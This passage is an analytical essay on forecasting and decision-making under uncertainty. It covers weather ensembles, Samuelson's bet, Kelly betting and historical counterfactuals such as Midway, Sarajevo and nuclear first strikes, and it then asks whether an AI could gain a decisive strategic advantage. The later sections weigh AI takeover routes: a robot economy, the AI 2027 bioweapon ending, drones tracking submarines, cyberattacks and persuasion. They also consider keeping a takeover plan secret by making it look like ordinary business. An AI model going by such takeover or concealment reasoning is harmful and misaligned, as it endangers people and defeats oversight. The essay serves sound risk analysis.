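Reliability alone does not make a forecast useful. If it rains on 40 percent of days in the long run, a forecast of 40 percent every day is reliable but gives no information about tomorrow in particular. Forecasters therefore also use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which rewards both reliability and precision; lower scores are better. For a single quantity, it is the same as the energy score that Brolly used to train closures. A forecast of 20 degrees with no spread scores 3 if the temperature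 is 23.

All these checks need many forecasts. Of 100 days with a reliable forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain, 70 will be wet, give or take 5. A single wet day would have been almost as likely if the true chance had been 60 percent.

### Physical and AI ensembles in 2025 and 2026

AI ensembles now score better than physical ones on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the errors of ECMWF's AI models several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of its physical model. The AI models' rain forecasts are about 10 percent better, which is worth half a day to a day of extra warning. They also locate tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimate their strength. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI models do better on extremes as well.

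*U-Cast* (2026) gives the CRPS of GenCast and of ECMWF's physical ensemble for the east–west wind ten metres above the ground:

| Days ahead | Physical ensemble | GenCast | GenCast's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.332 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 4% |

The result was different for wind speeds measured at weather stations. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared ECMWF's two ensembles with measurements from 9,246 stations in autumn 2025. The AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble's at every lead time. They suggest that the AI ensemble's coarser cells, about 30 kilometres wide, may be part of the reason. Both ensembles had too little spread, and both scored worse than a forecast made from each station's 50 most recent readings. When Kocsis and Baran corrected the ensembles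 using the errors of the previous 60 days, both beat that simple forecast up to 11 days ahead, and the gap between the two ensembles nearly closed.

Higher in the atmosphere, by contrast, Lang and Magnusson found that the AI ensemble's spread was too large for many variables, probably because it uses starting states that ECMWF tuned for the physical model, whose errors are larger. A system's forecasts can thus be overconfident for one quantity and underconfident for another. Reliability can also disappear when conditions change. ECMWF upgraded its physical model in May 2026, and the AI models did worse from the new starting states until ECMWF retrained them on examples of those states (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*).

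An ensemble can be reliable about rain in each of two towns and still misjudge the chance of rain in both, which matters to anyone whose plans depend on both. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained an AI ensemble only on its scores at separate locations and found that it still captured the joint patterns. But 50 runs can vary in only 49 independent directions, while the fields that Bonte and Vannitsem studied have 129,600 directions. They found that part of the forecast error lies outside the directions that the runs cover.

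### Samuelson's colleague

An electricity company that uses wind forecasts every day can rely on their long-run frequencies. Someone who must make a single irreversible decision gets only one outcome. Does the average over many imagined repetitions still matter to them?

The standard answer in economics is that an average can guide a single choice, if we average the right quantity. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing *expected utility*, the average of how much each outcome is worth to them, weighted by its probability. The proof does not assume that the choice is repeated, and it allows a loss of $100 to matter more than a gain of $200.

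In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a bet on a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. He would lose money overall only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson called this reasoning a fallacy. The most the colleague could lose had grown from $100 to $10,000, and the chance of a huge loss was small but not zero. He also proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to should refuse the whole sequence. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, the last one lowers their expected utility, so they would prefer 99 tosses to 100. The same argument then applies to the 99th toss, and so on back to the first.

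The theorem is correct, but its condition is very strict. Suppose the colleague's aversion to risk does not depend on his wealth, so that his utility has the form −e^(−aw) for wealth w. He refuses the single bet only if a is at least 0.0048 per dollar. He would then also refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning any amount, however large. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth refuses the bet only if they own less than $200.

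Samuelson warned that the theorem does not apply if the bet becomes acceptable at higher incomes. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) argues that accepting long runs of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) revisits examples of people who would reject one gamble but accept many. The colleague may therefore have been rational, although "the law of averages" was not a sufficient reason for his choice.

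Another possible rule is to choose the option more likely to leave you better off. Samuelson objected that this rule favours a bet with a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 percent chance of losing a million. It can also rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

### Peters's gamble and the Kelly rule

The physicist Ole Peters attributes the problem to averaging over imagined copies of the gambler. In his best-known example, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, the mean is about 131 times the original stake, while the median is about 0.005 times the stake.

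Both numbers are right because a few players win enormous amounts. About 86 percent of players end with less than they started with. Only about 1 in 2,300 players wins 67 or more times, but this group holds more than four fifths of the total money.

A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over many copies of a system equals its average over a long time in one copy. Wealth in this gamble isn't ergodic. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) argued that decision-makers have no access to many copies and should instead compare the rates at which their own wealth would grow over time. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) claimed that this approach would resolve many puzzles in economics.

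The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the stake that maximizes this growth rate. If the player bets a fraction f of their wealth each round and keeps the rest aside, one win and one loss together multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f².

This is largest at f = 0.25, so the player should bet a quarter of their wealth each time.

| Share of wealth bet each round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of ending ahead |
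|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.86 | 69% |
| 12.5% | 1.9 | 1.59 | 82% |

Economists accept this arithmetic but object to making it a rule for everyone. Maximizing the growth rate is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm is only one of many possible utility functions. Ross argued that advocates of the rule are in effect calling all other preferences irrational. Someone who understands the odds and wants the small chance of a fortune is not making a mistake by betting more.

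Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, criticized Peters directly. The Erasmus School of Economics, where Wakker and Wang worked, said they had shown that his work rested on "elementary misunderstandings". Peters (2020) replied in the same journal. The main defence of his work, set out in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), is that the growth of a crowd's average wealth is irrelevant to a gambler who cannot share in it. On this view, the utility function should be derived from how wealth changes, not assumed as a matter of taste. It is logarithmic when gains and losses multiply wealth and linear when they are added to it.

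Peters is right that a high mean can be a poor guide for one person, as his example shows. But the example does not refute expected utility theory, which never required anyone to maximize mean wealth. The growth rate does not solve the problem of a single choice either, because a player is almost sure to get close to that rate only over many rounds, just as the mean describes a crowd only if the crowd is large. After one toss, the player has either 1.5 or 0.6 times the stake, and must decide beforehand how bad 0.6 would be.

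### A plan of five steps

Suppose a single project has five independent steps, each 90 percent likely to succeed, and fails if any step does. Its chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. For the project to be 90 percent likely to succeed, each step would need about a 98 percent chance.

If the steps are not independent, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no two steps fail together, to 90 percent, if they all fail together. The 90 percent estimate for each step is also hard to check. Ten similar steps in the past would all have succeeded 35 percent of the time if the true chance was 90 percent, and 11 percent of the time if it was 80 percent. If the steps are independent but each is only 80 percent likely to succeed, the plan succeeds 33 percent of the time. A bid for world dominance would be a single attempt, with even less of a track record.

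### What a single player can do about variance

A player with only one attempt can still change the odds. If failure leaves the player able to start again, one attempt becomes several. It is usually better to check after each step and repeat only the step that failed. Assuming that repeats are independent and also succeed 90 percent of the time, the chances are:

| How the player runs the plan | Chance of success |
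|---|---|
| Any failure is final | 59% |
| One restart from the beginning | 83% |
| Two restarts from the beginning | 93% |
| One repeat of each failed step | 95% |

To correct a failing plan, a player must notice the failure in time, much as the sandpile controller needed to see the current state of every site. The player must also still be able to retreat, so it helps to take the riskiest steps early, before making commitments that cannot be undone.

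Waiting can help when information improves with time. Suppose conditions are favourable on 60 percent of days, and a forecast the day before is right 90 percent of the time, whether conditions turn out favourable or not. A player who acts only after a favourable forecast finds favourable conditions 93 percent of the time. But 42 percent of forecasts are unfavourable, and waiting after each of them may be too risky if a rival is catching up.

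Samuelson said his colleague should have split the stake by asking for 100 bets of $1 against $2. The expected gain is $50 and the largest possible loss is $100, as in the original single bet, but the standard deviation falls from $150 to $15. This works only if the outcomes are mostly independent and part of the prize is worth having. For example, a player who needs to hold one bridge gains nothing from holding a tenth of each of ten bridges.

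Reducing variance is a mistake for a player who will lose if things go as expected. An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minutes often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which makes both teams more likely to score. In Peters's gamble, suppose a player gets nothing unless their wealth grows at least fortyfold in 100 rounds. Betting a quarter of their wealth each round gives them about a 0.3 percent chance of reaching that target, and betting all of it gives them about a 2.8 percent chance. The bolder strategy is better only because this player has no use for a smaller gain and does not mind losing everything.

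## Historical cases: outcomes decided by totals and by particulars

A war happens only once, so historians judge whether totals or particulars decided its outcome by asking what would have happened if something had been different. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, examine the most direct form of this reasoning, "if X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred". Their collection includes rival accounts of the First World War by Richard Ned Lebow, Jack Levy and Paul Schroeder.

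The size of the margin is the simplest thing to check. If one side has several times what it needs, a single mishap rarely matters. The number of separate routes to the result also matters. Lebow imagines a house that burns down because of an unattended candle, a draughty window and a dead smoke-alarm battery. The house would have survived if any one of these had been absent. Death, by contrast, has many possible causes, and avoiding one disease leaves all the others. If four independent conditions each have an even chance, an outcome that needs all four happens 6 percent of the time, and an outcome that needs only one of them happens 94 percent of the time.

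Historians also ask which later outcomes would have changed if an event had gone differently. Schroeder argues that a French victory at Waterloo in 1815 would not have saved Napoleon, because the allied armies were overwhelmingly larger, but that it would almost certainly have destroyed the peace settlement the allies had just concluded.

All this evidence is weak because it depends on counterfactuals, and nobody can rerun history to test them. Lebow (2009) points out that historians can't avoid counterfactuals, since any claim that x caused y implies that y would not have happened without x. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that an outcome they could already explain had nearly gone another way. Schroeder adds that a large change to the past alters so much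 that its results can't be calculated, while a small one usually explains little. Counterfactuals are most convincing when they rest mainly on counts of things like ships or factories.

### Production in the Pacific war

The United States and Japan fought from December 1941 to August 1945. The carrier totals below come from the University of Oregon's Mapping History, and the aircraft totals are standard production figures.

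| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft built in 1942 | 47,800 | 8,900 |
| Aircraft built in 1943 | 85,900 | 16,700 |
| Aircraft built in 1944 | 96,300 | 28,200 |
| Aircraft built in 1945 | 49,800 | 11,100 |
| Aircraft carriers of all kinds | 117 | 17 |

Most of the American carriers were small escort ships, and many of the aircraft went to Europe, to allies or to training schools. But a quarter of the American aircraft would still have outnumbered all of Japan's.

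In June 1942, American carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet near Midway, an island in the central Pacific. Japan lost four carriers and the United States lost one. If the Americans had instead lost all three of their carriers there and the Japanese none, the remaining American carriers in all oceans could have held about 230 aircraft, by a rough count, and Japan's about 520.

Over the next eighteen months, however, the United States commissioned seven large Essex-class carriers, with room for about 90 aircraft each, and nine light carriers, with room for about 33 each. Japan added only a few converted ships. If neither side had lost another carrier, American carriers would have had room for about 1,150 aircraft at the end of 1943 and Japanese carriers for about 650. A forecaster could have predicted the American lead, because the US Navy had ordered eleven Essex-class carriers by the end of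 1940.

Japan could not catch up. The military writer John Whitman writes that the carrier programme its navy drew up on 30 June 1942, after the losses at Midway, was far beyond what the country's industry could build. American submarines and aircraft then cut off Japan's supplies. According to WW2 Weapons' *Military production of Japan*, imports of strategic raw materials fell by 54 percent between 1941 and 1944, and by 93 percent by 1945.

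Midway was also only one of several ways Japan could have lost its naval air power. Remembered Sky's *1942*, a blog history of the carrier war, attributes the loss of Japan's elite aircrews mainly to the long Solomon Islands campaign that followed. Losses at Midway were heavier among skilled technicians than among aircrews, with 721 technicians killed, more than 40 percent of those aboard.

If the United States had kept fighting, a Japanese victory at Midway would probably have delayed the American advance, perhaps by a year, without changing the outcome of the war. Japan's leaders knew about the industrial gap and hoped the Americans would accept a negotiated peace before it turned the war against Japan. The Japanese order for the Midway operation included the estimate that "the enemy lacks the will to fight". Production figures don't measure will, so they could not have refuted this estimate.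 But after the attack on Pearl Harbor, one more naval defeat seems unlikely to have made the American public accept such a peace.

### Ten twenty in the morning

The battle was much less predictable than the war. At about 10:20 on 4 June, three squadrons of American dive-bombers reached the Japanese carriers almost together and set three of the four on fire within minutes. Two squadrons had not found the enemy where they expected. Their leader kept searching although fuel was running low, then followed a lone Japanese destroyer hurrying back to the fleet. Nearly all his aircraft dived on the same carrier by mistake. Three pilots broke away to attack another, the *Akagi*, and destroyed it with a single direct hit.

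Cox (2017), director of the US Naval History and Heritage Command, calls the simultaneous arrival "a total fluke" in *H-006-4* and notes that up to an hour earlier the Battle of Midway had been shaping up as an American disaster. But the margin was wider than in the popular story, in which the bombs fell moments before the Japanese could launch a devastating strike. HistoryNet's review of *Shattered Sword* (2005), a history of the battle by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, explains that this scene is wrong.

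Parshall et al. (2001) argue in *Doctrine Matters* that the outcome at Midway depended on flight deck activity, not on when a Japanese scout's message arrived or how fast crews could change the bombs. The Japanese needed the decks to land and relaunch the fighters that were fending off one American attack after another, so they had no gap long enough to bring up a strike force. If the American dive-bombers had come ten minutes later, they would probably still have caught the Japanese unready. The earlier attacks did little damage, but by keeping the decks busy they made it more likely that the dive-bombers would find the Japanese unprepared.

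The forces were also fairly even. Cox (2017), in *H-006-1*, counts 233 aircraft on the American carriers and 127 on the island, against 248 on the Japanese carriers, and rejects the word "miracle". Someone with these numbers could have given the Americans reasonable odds, but could not have forecast that three Japanese carriers would be burning by half past ten.

A fifth Japanese carrier, the *Zuikaku*, missed the Battle of Midway because the Japanese trained carriers to fight in pairs. NHHC's *H-005-2* explains that damage to one ship of a pair badly weakened the other. The *Zuikaku* came through the Battle of the Coral Sea in May, but its partner was damaged, and Japan left both behind. Because the Japanese carriers were few and closely linked, damage to one kept two out of the battle, whereas the sinking of a single ship made almost no difference to the American production total.

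### Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914, a conspirator threw a bomb at the car of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. The bomb bounced off and exploded under the next car. After a ceremony at the city hall, the archduke insisted on visiting a wounded officer. The lead driver took a wrong turn, and the general in charge ordered the archduke's car to stop and back up. It halted in front of Gavrilo Princip, another conspirator, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks the great powers were at war.

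Many small changes would have kept the archduke alive, but historians disagree about whether war would have come anyway. Lebow doubts it, because another provocation probably would not have had the same combination of effects. The murder removed the leading opponent of war in Vienna, where the government had considered attacking Serbia three times in 1912 and 1913 and decided against it each time. It also let the German chancellor present the war as defensive, which he had to do to win the Social Democrats' support. A later crisis might also have been less likely to lead to war, because by about 1917 new Russian railways would have wrecked Germany's plan to defeat France before turning on Russia, and German generals might have had to adopt a defensive strategy.

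Levy accepts most of this analysis but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that German leaders could see their advantage shrinking, so they would have found another opportunity for war before it was gone. Schroeder goes further and holds that, although chance played a large part in the events of 1914, war had become unavoidable because the steps needed to preserve peace had become unthinkable to the governments involved.

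The disagreement depends on how likely the next crisis was to end in war. Europe had come through crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13 without a general war. If each crisis had a 50 percent chance of causing one, the chance of avoiding war in all four was 1 in 16. At 20 percent each, it was about 41 percent. Two more crises by 1917 would then have had a 36 percent chance of leading to war at the lower risk and a 75 percent chance at the higher one. Levy would reply that the risk was rising, which is plausible but hard to measure. The American Historical Association distinguishes between saying that the war would have occurred anyway and saying that it might have, and the record supports the second claim better.

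Even if some great war was close to certain, its date and participants were not. Lebow argues that if Germany had stayed on the defensive and left Belgium alone, Britain would have remained neutral.

The conspirators did not get what they wanted either. Colonel Apis, the Serbian officer who armed them, hoped to strengthen his position against his own government and did not expect war with Austria. He tried to call off the attack when he decided it would not help him. His government executed him in 1917. An actor can sometimes cause a particular event without being able to forecast its consequences.

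### Finding every submarine

The threat of nuclear retaliation depends on both totals and particulars. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,300. Each has roughly 1,700 strategic warheads deployed. These totals change slowly, so a forecast for next year based on this year's figures will usually be close.

A disarming first strike would have to destroy the other side's weapons before that side could fire them. Missile silos are in fixed, known locations, but submarines at sea are hidden. The United States has 14 submarines that carry long-range nuclear missiles, and about eight are typically at sea, each with around 90 warheads. Suppose an attacker can find and sink each of the eight with the same probability, independently of the others.

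| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance of sinking all eight | Average number of warheads left on them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 72 |
| 95% | 66% | 36 |
| 99% | 92% | 7 |

An attacker who sinks seven of the eight submarines has destroyed almost 90 percent of the force at sea but still faces 90 warheads. To have a 90 percent chance of sinking all eight, the attacker would need a 98.7 percent chance of sinking each one. The attacks would also have to be nearly simultaneous, because the first explosion would warn the other crews. The defender's task is far easier because one surviving submarine is enough to retaliate.

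The calculation changes if the submarines share a weakness. A new type of sensor or a stolen patrol plan might expose all of them at once. If either had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance of finding all eight would also be 90 percent. Having more submarines would then add little protection, just as insuring more houses on the same river does not make an insurer's losses more predictable.

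Large arsenals also don't rule out a war that starts by mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Levy writes that even the most successful cases of crisis management, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, involved many misperceptions and perhaps some luck.

### Four questions about a goal

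These cases suggest four questions to ask about any strategic goal:

1. Which quantity does success depend on?
2. How wide is the margin, compared with the likely error in estimating that quantity?
3. Can an opponent change the quantity, and how quickly?
4. If the attempt fails, can the actor repair the failure and continue?

| Goal | Quantity | Margin | Can an opponent change it? | Can failure be repaired? |
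|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat Japan, 1941–45 | Output of ships, aircraft and crews, if the public keeps supporting the war | More than four to one in aircraft | Hardly, since Japan could not reach the factories | Yes, with new ships within about 18 months |
| Destroy the carriers near Midway on 4 June | Whether a few squadrons find four ships in time | Probably less than an hour | Yes, by changing course | Partly, in later battles |
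| Strengthen Apis's position by killing the archduke | One man's route, then the reactions of several governments | A single turn of a car | Yes | No |
| Disarm the United States in a first strike | The position of every submarine at one moment | None | Yes, within hours | No |

The answers depend on how precisely one states the goal. "Defeat Japan" passes the test, but "defeat Japan by the end of 1943" might have failed it, because that deadline came too early for American production to make up for a lost battle.

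The margin also has to be in the quantity that decides the outcome. Iraq's army was large in 1991, but its size was a poor guide to the losses it could inflict. A wide margin is less reassuring when a failure would be irreversible. The Americans could gamble on moderate odds at Midway because more than a dozen carriers were under construction or on order. A country that attempted a disarming strike would have no comparable reserve if the strike failed.

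## Whether decisive strategic advantage depends on aggregates or particulars

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination, which is much harder to achieve than winning a war. In 1945 the United States had just defeated Japan, made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union stayed outside its control and ended its nuclear monopoly four years later by testing a bomb. American leaders never seriously tried to use the monopoly to rule the world, so we can't conclude that an attempt would have failed.

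Bostrom expected an AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage through "cognitive superpowers", tasks it would do far better than people. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman list these as hacking, technology research, economic productivity, social manipulation, strategizing and improving AI itself. They suggest four main routes to domination: economic growth, military technology, cyber operations and persuasion.

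### Economic and industrial growth

The strongest argument that a large lead is enough concerns industrial production. If AI systems could design and run factories that build robots, chips and more factories, one country or company might out-produce everyone else without having to forecast particular events. In one version of the argument, an AI does the work of ten trillion able people, each thinking a hundred times faster than a human and using robot bodies all over the world, so it hardly needs to be omniscient.

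AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* defends two assumptions behind this picture, arguing against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. In one ending of the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems wait until they have a robot economy large enough to run without human workers, then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

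How large a lead gets depends on how long the leader grows faster than everyone else. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output and its output doubles every year, while everyone else's doubles every 20 years. After some delay the others learn to grow as fast, and from then on the ratio of the leader's output to theirs stays the same.

| Delay before the others catch up in growth rate | Leader's output, compared with everyone else's combined |
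|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| 1 year | 0.64 |
| 2 years | 1.2 |
| 4 years | 4.6 |
| 6 years | 17 |

No large economy has ever grown this fast. China's doubled about every seven years at its best. But the example shows that a forecaster would need to know the length of the delay. Each extra year nearly doubles the final ratio, so an error of two years changes the leader's margin almost fourfold.

The delay depends on how technology spreads. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* contrasts *AI 2027* with the work of political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argued in 2024 that the spread of a technology through the whole economy shapes competition between great powers. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on Ding in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and expect AI's spread to take decades. Slow adoption at home would lower the leader's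 growth rate, but slow adoption by rivals would lengthen its lead. The leader can rebuild a factory that fails, so a single mishap matters little, but its rivals can copy its methods, cut off its supplies, sabotage its plants or threaten war.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion

In a conventional war, a lead in weapons works somewhat like a lead in output, because the stronger side can lose some battles and still win, although battle records show that numbers alone predict winners poorly. Disarming a nuclear power leaves much less room for failure. A missile defence that stopped each warhead with 99 percent probability would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping all of the roughly 720 warheads on the eight American submarines typically at sea.

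An attacker with a large enough lead might be able to use numbers in place of accuracy. Suppose it sends underwater drones to follow the eight submarines, and each drone has an even chance of keeping contact until the attack. With one drone per submarine, the attacker has a 0.4 percent chance of tracking all eight. With seven per submarine, the chance is 94 percent, and the attacker doesn't have to forecast where any submarine will go. This strongly suggests that production can turn a problem about particulars into one about totals, but the calculation assumes that the drones fail independently. If there is a one in five chance that the defender finds a way to mislead all of them, no number of drones gives the attacker better than an 80 percent chance. A defender who notices dozens of drones also has a good reason to look for a way to mislead them.

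A cyberattacker who needs only one of 100 independent weaknesses to work, each with a 3 percent chance of being usable, has a 95 percent chance of success. But an attacker who has to control 20 particular systems at once, with a 95 percent chance for each, succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Defenders can also respond within days by patching their software. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI often favours defenders, because they can probe their own systems and fix the faults first, and they cite Google's use of language models to test open-source software. Barak and Edelman expect AI to help people write far more software with mathematical proofs of security. Both points are reasonable, but new tools do not protect the many hospitals and power stations that run old software for years without updating it.

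Persuasion can aim to shift average opinion or to change a particular person's mind. A campaign that moves opinion by one point can decide a close election, and the other side can answer with its own campaign. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in many tests of AI persuasion, subjects who are persuaded lose nothing, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus that they could give to charity.

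*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, calls this prediction baseless. It cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. It also cites suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. Winning a debate is not the same as getting someone to act against their interests. The suicides are more relevant, but a few cases among a very large number of users are weak evidence about the chance of persuading one chosen official.

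The four questions from the historical cases give different answers within each route:

| Goal | Quantity | Margin | Can an opponent change it? | Can failure be repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-produce all rivals | Ratio of outputs | Wide if the lead lasts several years | Yes, usually over years | Yes |
| Win a conventional war | Weapons, and skill in using them | Hard to estimate | Yes, over months | Often |
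| Disarm a nuclear power | Whether any weapon survives | None | Yes, within hours | No |
| Break into some systems | Number of usable weaknesses | Wide | Yes, over days or months | Usually |
| Control chosen systems at one moment | Every one of them | Narrow | Yes, once someone notices | Rarely |
| Move public opinion | Average opinion | Depends on how close the vote is | Yes, with a rival campaign | At the next vote |
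| Win over one official | One person's decision | Unknown | Yes, by requiring a second signature | Rarely, if the official reports it |

Achieving the goals with wide margins would not give an actor world domination as long as several other countries have nuclear weapons. One with an enormous economy might buy off or outlast those countries, but that would give them years to respond.

### Chaos and the value of intelligence

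A second group of writers argues that unpredictable details limit what any intelligence can achieve. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask how much better than people an agent could be if its cognitive ability were unlimited but it still had to obey the laws of physics. It could play chess much better than people, but not tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly. In a chaotic system, they argue, even a perfect reasoner's performance is limited to a low level, because small measurement errors grow exponentially.

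The research group AI Impacts illustrates this with a simplified pinball table. The ball bounces without friction among three round discs, and the player wants to keep it there. Suppose two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

1. They hit a disc of radius R at points whose angles, seen from the disc's centre, differ by at least d/R.
2. A reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R.
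3. The next disc is at least a distance L away. When the balls get there, they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the gap grows at least fivefold at each bounce. After 12 bounces, a gap the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, so one ball could hit the centre of a disc while the other missed it completely. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from predicting the ball's path for much longer, because fixing its position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

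Better measurement helps very little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre keeps the error below the disc's radius for three bounces, and a million times that precision extends this to only eleven.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses the unpredictability of details to reject one kind of takeover story, in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, and a long chain of events that only the AI can foresee ends in disaster. The argument is convincing against stories like that, but AI Impacts adds that few people's worries depend on them.

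AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to brains. Networks of neurons can be chaotic, and the chaos typically amplifies small differences in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. If so, an AI could not manipulate people by testing thousands of messages on simulated copies of them. This argument is weaker than the one about pinball, because chaos in a person's neurons does not make it hard to predict that most people will accept a higher salary. AI Impacts acknowledges that some behavior is predictable. It also says it had not yet checked how well people can brainwash each other, which would be the obvious evidence.

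Barak and Edelman extend the argument to planning. They expect the benefit of extra intelligence to shrink as plans get longer, because far enough ahead a sophisticated forecast does no better than a rule of thumb. They compare a firm whose human chief executive uses AI engineers and advisers with one where an AI makes the strategic decisions itself and asks the board to trust plans that the AI cannot explain. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage.

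Their evidence includes Swedish army test scores, on which the heads of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, mayors 0.6 and doctors 1.2. They argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent if fast reasoning were the key to leadership. But the scores show who gets these jobs, not whether a cleverer person would do them better. AI Impacts suggests that leaders may also need charisma, which would explain the same data. It thinks extra intelligence still helps in a chaotic world, although each increase helps less, and it doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI.

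Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to the limit in some areas, such as geopolitical forecasting. They say it has a high "irreducible error", meaning error from chance that no forecaster can remove, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at it, especially teams with simple software. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that experts often mistake a human limit for a natural one. Predictions of protein structure had stalled at around 40 percent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay does not settle the question for one of the four routes.

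### Plans that need little prediction

Published replies to Heninger and Johnson accept that chaos limits prediction but deny that this would protect people from a superintelligence. One objection is that the same argument would rule out human achievements such as flying to the Moon, which people managed despite unpredictable weather and markets. Chaos would stop a superintelligence only if every route to its goal depended on something unpredictable, and nobody has shown that.

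Another reply is that a capable actor avoids situations it cannot predict. AI Impacts describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and then aim for a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back, so the ball rarely goes near the discs. Similarly, people cope with unpredictable weather by building roofs. An actor can also force an outcome that it could not forecast. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to compel them to be there.

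Correcting course is the other alternative to a long forecast. Suppose a pinball player could see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre and shrink again at each nudge, indefinitely. With a nudge after every third bounce, the error would reach 1.25 cm, still less than the radius of a disc. With a nudge after every fourth, it would reach 6.25 cm, and the player would lose control. So correction replaces one long forecast with many short ones, each reaching only to the next correction.

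I think this reply refutes the claim that chaos alone makes a superintelligence harmless. It is much weaker when applied to a plan that has to work the first time, in secret and against opponents who respond.

Barak and Edelman note that AlphaZero, the AI system that taught itself chess, could return to the same position and try another move. Nobody can replay a war this way. An actor seeking world domination can rehearse in a simulation but cannot check the simulation against earlier attempts. An AI may also be poor at updating on new evidence. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which language models revised their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently, although newer models may do better.

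Corrections make a plan harder to keep secret, because each one is an action that someone might notice. If each has a 2 percent chance of giving the plan away, the plan has a 36 percent chance of staying secret through 50 corrections. Recruiting people is riskier. Suppose an actor needs one accomplice and approaches 10,000 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing. About ten would agree, but if one in a hundred of the others told the authorities, there would be about 100 reports.

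**Opponents who respond.** Unlike a passive chaotic system, an enemy tries to escape control, and one way to do so is to act at random. If a leader rolls a ten-sided die to choose which of ten houses to sleep in, no intelligence can guess the house correctly more than 10 percent of the time.

The best answer to these objections is to choose a plan that does not look like an attack. A company whose factories grow every year can correct its mistakes in the open, and each step looks like ordinary business. Its opponents may also fail to recognize something that has never happened before. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* describes such a failure in 1962, when the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Because the Soviet Union had never done anything like it, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that it had not put offensive missiles there. The article uses the example to warn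 about forecasts from historical data, and the warning would apply to an AI planning a takeover as well as to the people trying to detect one.

### AI forecasters against people

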